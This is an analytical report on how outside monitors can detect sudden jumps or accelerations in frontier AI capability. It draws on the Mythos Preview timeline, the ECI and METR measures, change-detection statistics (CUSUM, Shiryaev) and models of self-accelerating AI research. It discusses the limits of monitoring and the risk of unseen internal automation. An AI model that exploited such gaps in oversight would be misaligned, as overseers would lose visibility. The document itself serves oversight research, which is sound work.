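# Detecting sudden jumps in AI capability from sparse, delayed and self-reported evaluations

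## What a capability jump is and how outsiders learn of one

A capability jump is a larger rise in what AI systems can do than one would expect from earlier progress. Developers can see a jump in their own test results as it happens, but monitors mostly cannot. Monitors are anyone outside a developer who tracks AI capability, such as research institutes, government bodies and independent evaluators. They try to track the frontier, which is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, but they see the public frontier, which is the systems whose results are known outside the companies. A change at the frontier takes weeks or months to appear in the public frontier.

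### One model, from training to trend chart

During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff at the AI company Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be unusually strong. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's test results, Anthropic put an early version through a 24-hour safety review and opened it to its own staff on 24 February 2026. Training continued after that, and most of the published results describe a later, final snapshot. Because the end of training is hard to date, 24 February is the firmer date to count from.

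Internal testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Several outside organisations, including government bodies, also tested it before release. Among them were METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects test results from across the industry. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. The company withheld the model from general sale and gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software.

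The first trend chart to show the jump was Anthropic's own, printed in that card. It showed the company's rate of progress rising by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where one places the break, with wide error bars on the newest point. Outside measurements took longer to appear. On 8 May METR added an early version of the model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of measurements, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. On 11 June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. By then, Anthropic's staff had worked with some version of the model for 107 days.

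Mythos Preview does not appear on the main public chart of general capability, Epoch AI's frontier series, which goes directly from GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March) to GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April). The next Anthropic model in the series, Claude Fable 5 (June), is a configuration of what Anthropic (2026) describes as a new model.

### How the two main measures work

Most of these charts rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score at the end. A single benchmark is a short ruler. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%, so it separates models only in the stretch between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many short rulers into a long one, and Epoch AI uses their method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its single score per model. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows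 an S-shaped curve:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty has a predicted score of 88% and a model four units above it has one of 98%, so the last two units add only ten percentage points.

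Nobody observes C or D directly. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 published and in-house scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs (own arithmetic). The method works despite these gaps as long as enough models share enough benchmarks, so they dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

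The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, since adding the same amount to every C and every D changes no prediction. On the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. The 20-point gap between these two models, released less than fourteen months apart, is probably the easiest way to get a feel for the numbers.

METR's time horizon is a more tangible measure, based on the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve with the same S-shape as above, using the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

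A model with a two-hour horizon may always solve some two-hour tasks and never solve others, rather than solving each one half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Because the relationship is logarithmic, gaining a fixed number of ECI points corresponds to multiplying the horizon by a fixed factor, so steady growth on the ECI appears as regular doubling on METR's chart.

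### Level jump and acceleration

The frontier can rise above its old trend in two ways. A level jump is a sudden one-off rise, after which growth continues at the old rate. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the growth rate. The table illustrates both with invented numbers. The frontier starts at 160 ECI points and has been growing by 15 points a year (Epoch AI puts the actual rate since September 2024 at 14). It then either jumps by 6 points or starts growing twice as fast.

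| Months after the change | Old trend | After a 6-point level jump | After growth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 166.0 | 160.0 |
| 1 | 161.3 | 167.3 | 162.5 |
| 3 | 163.8 | 169.8 | 167.5 |
| 6 | 167.5 | 173.5 | 175.0 |
| 12 | 175.0 | 181.0 | 190.0 |

A six-point level jump puts the frontier about five months ahead of its previous trend and leaves it there. An acceleration that doubles the growth rate produces a lead of only 1.25 points after a month, but it overtakes the jump shortly before the fifth month, and after a year the lead is 15 points and still growing. The acceleration therefore has larger consequences but is harder to detect early. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a recent frontier model extends about three points either way. The jump exceeds that margin with the first model that outsiders test, while the acceleration's lead after a month is well within it.

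With few data points, a one-off jump can also look identical to a lasting acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Anthropic's chart, reports that growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5. If the break is placed one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. But the steeper line in the second case runs through only two models, released two months apart, so it fits a one-off jump as well as a lasting acceleration, and only later models can settle which it was. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

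### Where the delay comes from

The time from a change to a monitor's alarm, the detection delay, has three parts:

detection delay = disclosure delay + accumulation delay + time to decide

Disclosure delay is the time between a developer having a capability and a monitor receiving data that shows it. For the general public, the delay for Mythos Preview was at least 42 days. It was shorter for METR and Epoch AI, which had the model before release. However, METR's policy is to publish a time horizon only once a model is public, so its early access does not shorten the delay for its readers.

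Accumulation delay is the extra time needed to collect enough data to tell a real change from noise. After the card appeared, some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes the confusion to some tests having used the weaker early version and to several benchmarks being so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks later showed a difference between them. Testing also takes time, which METR estimates at one to two weeks per model, mostly for setting up access, restarting failed runs and checking whether the model cheated.

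The last part is the time someone needs to decide what the data mean and whether to say so. Anthropic saw a bend in its own chart and still had to work out whether AI assistance had caused it. It interviewed the researchers involved, surveyed staff on their productivity and followed up individual claims of AI-made discoveries. It concluded that human research explained the gains, and that the model fell short of its threshold for automated AI research, a judgement it held "with less confidence than for any prior model". An outside monitor faces similar questions with less information. In practice the last two parts overlap, and the 65 days between the card and Epoch AI's analysis include some of each.

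A monitor can detect a jump sooner by requiring less evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. Suppose that about seven new frontier models arrive each year, roughly the pace in Epoch AI's series, that each score has an independent, normally distributed error that is within 3 points either way 90% of the time, and that the monitor knows the old trend exactly. If it raises an alarm whenever a model scores more than 3 points above trend, noise alone will cause at least one false alarm in about 30% of years. If growth doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the new trend takes 2.4 months to rise 3 points above the old one. Raising the threshold to 4.25 points cuts the risk of a false alarm to about 7% a year but lengthens that delay to 3.4 months.

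Real monitors do worse, because they have to estimate the old trend from the same noisy scores. Ho and colleagues tested a detector on simulated data, and it flagged an acceleration in an average of 38% of the cases where there was none. They recommend using it to prompt closer investigation, which seems right given how often it raises false alarms.

### Who is watching, and with what

Epoch AI works mainly from published scores, supplemented by its own tests. For its cybersecurity index, it took OpenAI's results from OpenAI's system cards and read the UK government's results off published charts. It could not include Mythos Preview's result on a simulated attack on an industrial network, because the testers had not published the average score that the index requires. Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed every time. METR runs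 its own tests, some of them on models that developers share before release.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models itself too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 systems since November 2023. It was the institute's first public analysis of trends, two years into the testing, and it doesn't compare individual models or developers. A monitor can know a good deal more than it tells the public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has a comparable role and gets early access through voluntary agreements with developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, relies more on legal filings because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report and document them.

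The data that reach these bodies have three defects, and each needs a different remedy.

Evaluations are sparse. Epoch AI's frontier series has 13 models between September 2024 and June 2026, with a gap of 104 days between two consecutive models. METR, which has limited staff, says it has no time horizon for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

Evaluations are delayed. If a developer keeps a model internal for three months, outsiders who test every model on its release day still learn of it three months late. Only earlier access or reporting would shorten that delay.

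The evaluations are also largely self-reported. The developer chooses which tests to run, which snapshot of the model to test, and which results to publish. Anthropic's chart is again an example, though a fairly candid one. It rests on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders cannot recompute it. Anthropic calls the interviews behind its explanation the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the research advance are sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information. It also cut passages from the public version of its risk report on the model. None of this suggests that the figures are wrong, but outsiders would have to take a developer's word for its results even if it reported them every week, on the day of each test.

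### Why an early alarm matters

Even a one-off jump can leave others little time to prepare. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that software maintainers could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, but this head start depended on Anthropic's choice to provide it.

The larger concern is that AI systems may speed up AI research itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a feedback loop in which better systems do more of the research that produces still better systems. They estimate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if returns to research effort stay at the levels found in past data and no other bottleneck appears. They call the evidence preliminary, and they find it mixed on one of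 the main possible obstacles, the computing power that experiments need.

If they are even partly right, a fixed reporting delay will hide more progress as progress speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a three-month delay would hide what now takes two and a half years. Chan and colleagues add that companies use these systems internally first, where substantial automation could take place unseen. They also say that current mandatory reporting either does not adequately cover this internal use or does not specify which indicators companies must report.

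## How much data a reliable alarm needs

An alarm that goes off only when a single model scores 3 points above trend wastes evidence, because it uses only the latest score. Three models in a row that each score 2 points above trend would never set it off, although together they are stronger evidence of a change than one model at 3 points. A better rule adds up the evidence across scores. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) surveys the theory of such rules, which began in factory quality control and is now also used to detect epidemics and computer intrusions. In each case, the statistical behaviour of a stream of readings changes at an unknown time, and the monitor tries to detect the change quickly without raising many false alarms.

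For data of a given quality, the theory sets a minimum detection delay. Better statistics could reduce the delay to that minimum at most, and any further reduction would require better or earlier data.

### Weighing a single reading

Suppose that a model's score scatters around the old trend before a change, and around a level 5 ECI points higher after it, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both cases. A new model scores 4 points above trend. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that score if the change has happened, divided by its probability if it has not:

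L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

Here f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of readings before and after the change. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and a shift of size μ, the natural logarithm of the ratio is a straight line in the reading x, counted from the old trend:

log L(x) = (μ / σ²) × (x − μ/2)

With μ = 5 and σ = 2, this is 1.25 × (x − 2.5). A reading of 4 gives 1.875, so that score is about 6.5 times as probable after a change as before one. A reading of 2.5, halfway between the two levels, gives zero because it is equally probable before and after a change. Logarithms are convenient because the values from independent readings can be added.

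The average of log L is negative before the change and positive after it. The average after the change is the information per reading, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D(f₁‖f₀). For a shift in normal noise, it equals μ²/(2σ²), which is 3.125 log units in this example. It grows with the square of the shift, so a jump half as large gives a quarter of the information.

### The cumulative-sum rule

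The statistician E. S. Page proposed the standard way to add the evidence up, the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM. The monitor keeps a running total W that starts at zero. After each reading it adds log L, and if the total falls below zero, it resets the total to zero:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + log L(x))

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold *b*. The reset is needed because the start date of the change is unknown. Without it, two years without a jump would build up a large negative total, which would delay detection of a real one. The reset keeps W equal to the evidence for a change counted from whichever start date gives the largest total.

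The table shows the rule applied to four invented monthly readings, using the 5-point jump described above and a threshold of 3. The last column shows a different rule, which is explained below the table.

| Month | Reading above old trend | log L | CUSUM total | Probability that the change has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1.9 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 2 | −2 | −5.6 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | +4 | +1.9 | 1.9 | 12% |
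| 4 | +6 | +4.4 | 6.3 | 93% |

The reading of +4 raises the total but not far enough, and the alarm comes in month 4.

The last column comes from the mathematician Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian version, in which the monitor also has a view on how often changes happen. Let ρ be the chance that a change begins in any given month, if none has begun so far; the table uses 2%. The monitor keeps a probability *p* that the change has already happened and updates it twice a month. It first adds the chance that the change has just begun, and then it weighs the new reading by Bayes' rule:

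p′ = p + (1 − p) × ρ

p(new) = p′ × L(x) / (p′ × L(x) + 1 − p′)

The monitor raises the alarm when *p* passes a set level. If the level is 95%, at most 5% of alarms are false, provided that ρ and the two distributions are right. At that level, the monitor in the table would wait for another reading after month 4.

Both rules have been proven the best possible when readings are independent and their distributions are known. Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay of any rule with the same probability of a false alarm. CUSUM, which doesn't require a probability for the start date, has the shortest delay of any rule with the same rate of false alarms when the change comes at the least convenient moment.

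### The price of fewer false alarms

For CUSUM, a threshold of *b* guarantees an average of at least e^b readings between false alarms. The delay after a real change is then approximately

delay in readings ≈ log(readings between false alarms) / information per reading

The delay grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, so each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds the same number of readings, 2.3 divided by the information per reading. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule on a shift of one standard deviation and found an average delay of 6.9 readings with a 12% chance of a false alarm. Cutting that chance by a factor of about 200 raised the delay to 18.6 readings, and cutting it by a further factor of 100 raised it to 27.6.

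The delay is more sensitive to the denominator. In another of their examples, the shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the data, and the alarm comes about 500 readings after the change. A monitor of frontier AI will never have that many comparable readings of a single change.

The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare. At the 12% setting, even a refined version predicted 10.3 readings, while the simulation gave 6.9. For the loose thresholds that a monitor with few readings has to use, the formula gives the right order of magnitude but not a precise number of readings.

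A monitor also rarely knows how large the change will be. The usual remedy is to estimate, after each reading, the size that best fits the data so far, and to compute the likelihood ratio for that size. As false alarms are made rarer, the detection delay approaches, to first order, that of a monitor that knew the size all along. At moderate false-alarm rates, not knowing the size does lengthen the delay, and Veeravalli and Banerjee report that a rule built for the least favourable plausible change can then do much better. The theory more often takes the old behaviour as known, on the grounds that changes are rare and leave time to study it. That assumption is optimistic here, because only about seven frontier models appear each year and the trend already steepened in 2024.

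### A worked example in ECI points (own arithmetic)

In this example, an analyst knows the old trend exactly and knows what kind of change to look for, but not when it will occur. The readings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 ECI points. The analyst sets the alarm threshold at 3 log units, which for the ordinary CUSUM rule guarantees an average of at least 20 readings between false alarms. Each of these assumptions except the threshold, which is a choice, makes detection look easier than it is in practice.

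A level jump of 5 points supplies 3.125 log units per reading, so the expected number of readings before an alarm is 3 / 3.125, or about one. The alarm goes off at the first reading after the jump about half the time, and by the second more than 80% of the time. If disclosure takes three months, that wait is nearly the whole detection delay, and better statistics can do almost nothing to shorten it.

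An acceleration behaves differently. In the earlier example, growth doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, so the frontier gains an extra *g* = 1.25 points a month on the old trend. A reading taken *t* months after the change lies, on average, *g* × *t* points above that trend and therefore supplies (*g* × *t*)² / (2σ²) log units. With *r* readings a month, the expected evidence after *T* months is the sum of these contributions:

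r × ∫₀ᵀ (g t)² / (2σ²) dt = r g² T³ / (6σ²)

Setting this equal to the threshold *b* and solving for *T* gives the accumulation delay:

T = (6σ²b / (g² r))^(1/3)

With σ = 2, *b* = 3 and *g* = 1.25, the numerator is 72 and *g*² is 1.5625, so *T* is the cube root of 46/*r*. CUSUM's simple recursion no longer works because the weight of a reading depends on how long ago the change began. The monitor has to compute the total for every possible start date and take the largest.

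| Readings a month | Accumulation delay (months) | Total with a three-month disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (about seven a year) | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

Taking readings eight times as often only halves the accumulation delay, because most of the extra readings come too early to provide much evidence. One month after the change, a reading provides 0.2 log units of evidence. After four months, when the new trend is 5 points above the old one, a single reading provides 3.1, as much as the whole threshold. Seven eighths of the evidence accumulated by the time of the alarm comes from the second half of the waiting period, however often the monitor takes readings.

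Each month cut from the disclosure delay makes the alarm come a month earlier, for both jumps and accelerations. To save a month by measuring more often instead, a monitor that takes one reading a month would need 2.7 readings a month. It would need about 12 a month to save two months, and about 230 to save three.

Even this overstates the benefit of frequent measurement, because a fixed threshold fixes the rate of false alarms per reading, not per year. A monitor with eight readings a month has eight times as many chances of a false alarm as a monitor with one. To keep false alarms as rare per year as with one reading a month, it has to raise the threshold by log 8, from 3 to about 5.1, which lengthens the accumulation delay from 1.8 months to about 2.1.

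Improving the precision of readings helps somewhat more than adding readings. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the information in each reading, which has the same effect as taking four times as many and cuts the accumulation delay from 3.6 months to 2.3. But the delay is still inversely proportional to the cube root of the information, so refining measurements of the level of capability cannot reveal an acceleration in days rather than months. That would require measuring a different quantity, one that responds to the change at once.

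### Why eight tests of one model are not eight readings

The table assumes that each reading has an independent error. Testing different models comes close to meeting that assumption, but the supply of new frontier models is limited. It is easier to run more tests on the same model, but those tests share part of their error. If the developer supplied a weak snapshot, or the testers failed to elicit the model's full ability, every score will be too low. If the model is unusually good at benchmark-style questions, every score will be too high. Averaging over more tests reduces the errors specific to each test but not the error they share.

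In a hypothetical example (own arithmetic), half of the error variance of 4 is shared by all tests of the same model and the other half is specific to each test. The average of eight tests on one model then has a variance of 2 + 2/8 = 2.25, whereas the average of eight independent readings would have a variance of 0.5. The eight tests are equivalent to only 1.8 independent readings, and even an unlimited number of tests would be equivalent to just two. For a monitor that sees one new model a month and runs eight tests on each, the accumulation delay for the acceleration above is about 3 months, compared with 3.6 for a single test per model and 1.8 for eight independent readings.

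A monitor that ignores the error that the tests share will also raise false alarms. Suppose eight tests put a model 1.5 points above trend on average. Chance would produce an excess that large in about one in 60 models if the errors were independent, but in about one in six if half of the error variance were shared.

The theory can handle dependent readings. In the versions Veeravalli and Banerjee describe, the result keeps the same form, with the information in the denominator replaced by the long-run average of what each reading adds, given all the earlier ones. A repeated test that mostly repeats an earlier error adds little to that average. But the monitor has to know how the readings depend on each other, and for AI benchmarks somebody would first have to estimate this dependence from the same short record.

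### When readings are few or expensive

So far the monitor has taken every reading it could get. Researchers have also studied monitoring when each reading uses resources. The results are encouraging, but they depend on the monitor being free to choose when to take readings, and outside monitors of AI mostly lack that freedom.

*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) modifies CUSUM so that the monitor can skip readings. When the running total falls below zero, the monitor stops measuring and, instead of resetting the total, adds a small fixed amount to it each period. Measurement resumes when the total is back at zero. The stronger the evidence against a change in the last readings, the longer the pause. In the ECI example, a model exactly on trend takes the total from zero to −3.1. With an increment of 1 a month, the monitor would then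 skip the next four monthly readings (own arithmetic). A cap on how far the total can fall limits the length of the pause.

This greatly reduces the number of measurements and adds little delay. Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that, as false alarms become rare, the delay approaches that of ordinary CUSUM for any fixed share of time spent measuring before the change. They had earlier proved the same for Shiryaev's rule, using a monitor that measures only while the probability of a change is above a lower threshold. In simulations of that version, with normal noise and moderate false-alarm rates, the monitor took less than half as many readings as the original rule, and its delay stayed within 10% of the original's. A monitor that skipped readings at random did substantially worse.

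The saving is possible because the monitor can measure at full rate as soon as the data suggest a change, and skips readings only when they would add little information. Outsiders who follow frontier AI usually cannot order an extra reading when they suspect a jump. They get one when a developer releases a model or grants access, so their schedule is closer to the coin toss. The result therefore supports a right to test on demand more than it supports settling for sparse data. Also, the fewer readings the monitor is allowed, the rarer false alarms must be before the guarantee describes its actual performance.

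Bayraktar and Kravitz (2012), in *Quickest Detection with Discretely Controlled Observations*, study a harsher case, in which the monitor has a fixed number of observations for the whole task. Their example is a battery-powered sensor with enough charge for a set number of measurements. After each observation, the monitor can immediately decide when to make the next, because it will receive no new information in between. It should never raise the alarm while it still has observations left, because it may as well use them before deciding. As the number of observations grows, the expected penalty for false alarms and delay falls towards that of continuous monitoring, but they call this convergence "rather slow".

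They also let observations become available one by one at random times, which describes frontier releases fairly well. The monitor can save observations for later but cannot make them arrive sooner. Here too, performance approaches that of continuous monitoring only slowly as the arrival rate rises. Each of their observations records everything that has accumulated since the previous one, including noise, whereas a benchmark score measures the present level with an error that does not grow with the gap between observations. Their numbers would not carry over to the ECI, but the disadvantage of having no control over the timing should.

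Their solution also covers a monitor that has run out of observations. The probability that a change has happened keeps rising with time, and eventually becomes high enough to justify an alarm without new data. If changes come once every two years on average, and a month of delay is a twentieth as bad as a false alarm, a monitor that starts with no sign of a change and never receives a reading should raise an alarm after about 14.5 months (own arithmetic from their formula). Both inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. But it means that an outsider can't keep assuming that nothing has changed just because a developer has reported nothing.

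### Telling steady from self-accelerating progress

In the ECI example, the growth rate doubles once, but the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe would make growth accelerate repeatedly. In an October preprint, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask how soon an ideal observer could tell such a process from steady exponential progress.

In their model, progress consists of separate improvements, each of which multiplies capability by the same factor. The waiting time until the next improvement is random, with a constant average if progress is steady. If progress is self-accelerating, each improvement shortens the average wait for the next, because better systems do faster research. Using central estimates from Chan and colleagues, Li and colleagues assume that doubling capability raises the rate of improvement by about 31%. The waits then shrink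 so fast that infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time. Chan and colleagues treat the end of that period as the point where the equation breaks down, not as a prediction, but it is still a useful marker of how much of the process lies ahead.

The observer sees every improvement and the exact time at which it arrives. It knows the initial rate and knows how strong the acceleration would be if there is one. After a number of improvements fixed in advance, it makes one decision between the two hypotheses. Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. For small ℓ, the number of improvements the observer needs to keep both kinds of error at 5% is approximately

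n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

This cube-root law arises for the same reason as the cube root in the ECI example. After *k* improvements the logarithm of the rate has drifted by *k*ℓ, so the next waiting time provides information proportional to (*k*ℓ)². Summed over *n* waiting times, the information grows as ℓ²*n*³, and the observer can decide once the sum reaches a fixed amount. An acceleration one eighth as strong per improvement therefore takes only four times as many improvements to recognise.

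How much warning this gives depends on whether progress comes in small or large steps. Li and colleagues computed exact values for four sizes of improvement, starting from a pace at which capability doubles roughly every 4.5 months.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Average time to the decision (months) | Average time remaining (months) | 5–95% range of time remaining (months) | Share of the expected time remaining |
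|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.07 | 9.36–10.82 | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.56 | 4.40–6.88 | 33% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.67 | 0.85–2.80 | 9% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.64 | 1% |

When the process consists of many small improvements, the randomness of individual waiting times averages out, so the observer can decide while most of the process is still ahead. A few large improvements provide so few waiting times that the process is almost over by the time the observer has enough of them to decide.

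Disclosure delay reduces the remaining time further. If the complete record reached the observer three months late, an average of about 7 months would remain before the marker date in the 1% case. In the case of doublings, the marker date would already have passed more than 95% of the time (own arithmetic). Outsiders mostly see progress as a small number of model releases, which resembles the lower rows of the table even if the underlying research consists of many small steps. Combining small improvements before publishing them loses timing information that no analysis of the coarser record can recover.

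In the same model, even an observer who knows every parameter cannot predict the remaining time precisely, and the relative uncertainty does not shrink as the end approaches. If each improvement is a doubling, a response that takes twelve months has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it begins while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The model starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a response begun at the start would have less than a 95% chance.

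These figures illustrate a theorem, and Li and colleagues say they are not forecasts. The warning time ranges from ten months to about a week depending on the size of an improvement, a free parameter that nobody has measured. The strength of the feedback is just as uncertain. The 90% interval they take from Chan and colleagues includes values at which progress never runs away. In a variant with a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research, the model no longer reaches infinity at a finite date, though growth is still faster than exponential.

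The test is also easier than a real monitor's task because it assumes a known baseline rate. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who had to estimate that rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown and may be arbitrarily small, no test with a fixed number of observations can guarantee a low error rate. The test also assumes that the observer decides only once. Any real monitor would check again after every improvement, and the error rates above do not include the false alarms these repeated checks could add.

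Most importantly, the acceleration in the test begins with the first observation, whereas a real monitor has to find the onset within a longer record. CUSUM solves this problem for simpler changes, but Li and colleagues leave it open for accelerations.

The theorem's observer sees only arrival times. A real monitor could do better if it could see how much of a developer's research is already done by AI systems, because that would be evidence of the feedback itself. The theorem sets no limit on how early a monitor could settle the question with such evidence.

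## Simulations and past data on detecting faster progress

The delays calculated so far assume a known trend and known noise. In a December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues tested how well a monitor does when it has to estimate both from patchy benchmark scores. They first used simulated scores, where they had set the date of the change, and then the real record. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of the five authors; the other three work at Epoch AI.

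### A simulated doubling of growth

In the simulation, capability follows a straight line that becomes steeper at a set date, such as the start of 2027. In the example settings, 600 models appear at random dates over ten years, each a little above or below the line. Thirty benchmarks cover the same period, and their difficulty keeps rising at the old rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation uses only scores between about 5% and 95%.

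The detector uses only these scores. It estimates each model's capability the same way the real index does, focuses on the frontier models, and fits a line with one bend, placed where the fit is best. It raises an alarm if the slope after the bend is more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the detector caught a doubling of growth within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long, close to the factor of four expected from the cube-root rule (own arithmetic). The share of models that sped up mattered less. Detection was 27% faster when all of them accelerated than when only a quarter did.

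The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time in the simulation, although by the same rule a quadrupling of growth should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, and an eightfold rise about a quarter as long (own arithmetic). Ho and colleagues call the result surprising but do not explain it. One possible reason is that the fit needs a minimum number of models after the bend, however steep the new slope is. If so, two to three months is close to the shortest detection time this detector can achieve, even for a much larger acceleration.

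The detector's speed also has to be weighed against its false-alarm rate, which averages 38% and ranges from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The paper doesn't report how often the detector missed a real change. Even if it never did, at the average false-alarm rate an alarm would be only 2.6 times as probable with a doubling as without one (own arithmetic). An analyst who had put the chance of a doubling at 10% should then raise it to 23% after an alarm, or to 44% at the lowest false-alarm rate and 17% at the highest. In the units of the previous section, an alarm at the average rate provides at most about one log unit of evidence, a third of the threshold in the worked example.

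Epoch AI's summary of the paper says the method can "reliably detect" a twofold speedup within two to three months. "Reliably" is too strong, and the summary omits the false-alarm rate. The paper itself is more careful, calling the detector ad hoc and suggesting methods from sequential testing, the field that includes CUSUM. These methods require an estimate of how large the errors are, so a recent change to the ECI may help. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

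### What the two to three months leave out

In the simulation, each model's scores are available from the model's date, so there is no disclosure delay. The two to three months therefore include only accumulation delay. Adding Mythos Preview's 42-day disclosure delay, for example, would bring the total to about three and a half to four and a half months.

Each simulated model also receives all its scores at once, usually seven or eight. Real scores arrive over time, and the paper drops models with three or fewer benchmarks, so a new model does not count until its fourth score appears. If results came in at an average of one a week, that would add four weeks (own arithmetic). The rule thus delays the models that would reveal a change. A model that outsiders cannot run may never qualify.

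A larger difference is the number of useful models. The simulated rate of 60 models a year looks realistic, because the real data set has 179, most of them released within a span of less than three years. But nearly all simulated models lie close to the trend, whereas most real models are of little use for locating the frontier. The paper's example of a noise level is 0.05 units on its own scale, or about 1.2 ECI points (own conversion, from the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on both scales). Real models vary much more. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, three models released within three days of each other in August 2025 have scores of 140, 144 and 150.

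My own rough calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that the monitor knows when the change began and at what level. With five models a month and an error of 1.2 points, three months of data give the new growth rate with a standard error of about 2 points a year. If only a quarter of the simulated models count as frontier models, the standard error is about 4. For a real monitor with seven frontier models a year and an error of 2 points, it is about 10 after three months, while the difference between the old and new rates is 15. That monitor needs six months to get the standard error below 4. The simulated delay is therefore better read as what a monitor could achieve if the industry released far more frontier models than it does.

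The paper does not report how the delay depends on the number of models. It also does not cover gradual change, since the simulated acceleration always starts on a single day. Epoch AI's summary lists this as a limitation because a real acceleration might build up continuously.

### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues then ran the detector on the real scores of models from 2023 to November 2025. It placed a bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year (about 8 to 16 ECI points a year). The detector did not go off because the ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was below the alarm threshold of 2.

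This near miss is due more to the choice of threshold than to what happened in 2024. A fixed cut-off of 2 treats an estimate of 1.95 the same as one of 1.0, even though 1.95 is much closer to 2.05. It is also poorly suited to detecting a doubling, because the estimated ratio for a true doubling will fall below 2 about half the time, however much data there is. A lower threshold would have caught the 2024 change but raised a false-alarm rate that is already high.

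Other estimates also show growth speeding up in 2024, but they differ on exactly when and by how much. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio in Ho and colleagues' test to 1.7. Epoch AI later analyzed the ECI and found that growth increased by about 90%, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. For METR's time horizon, Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, while Epoch AI estimates an acceleration of only 40%.

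| Measure and data | Date of the break | Growth after the break divided by growth before |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index, models from 2023 on | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Benchmark index, earlier models included | mid-2024 | 1.7 |
| ECI, data back to December 2021 | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Time horizon, from doubling times of 7 and 4 months | 2024 | 1.75 |
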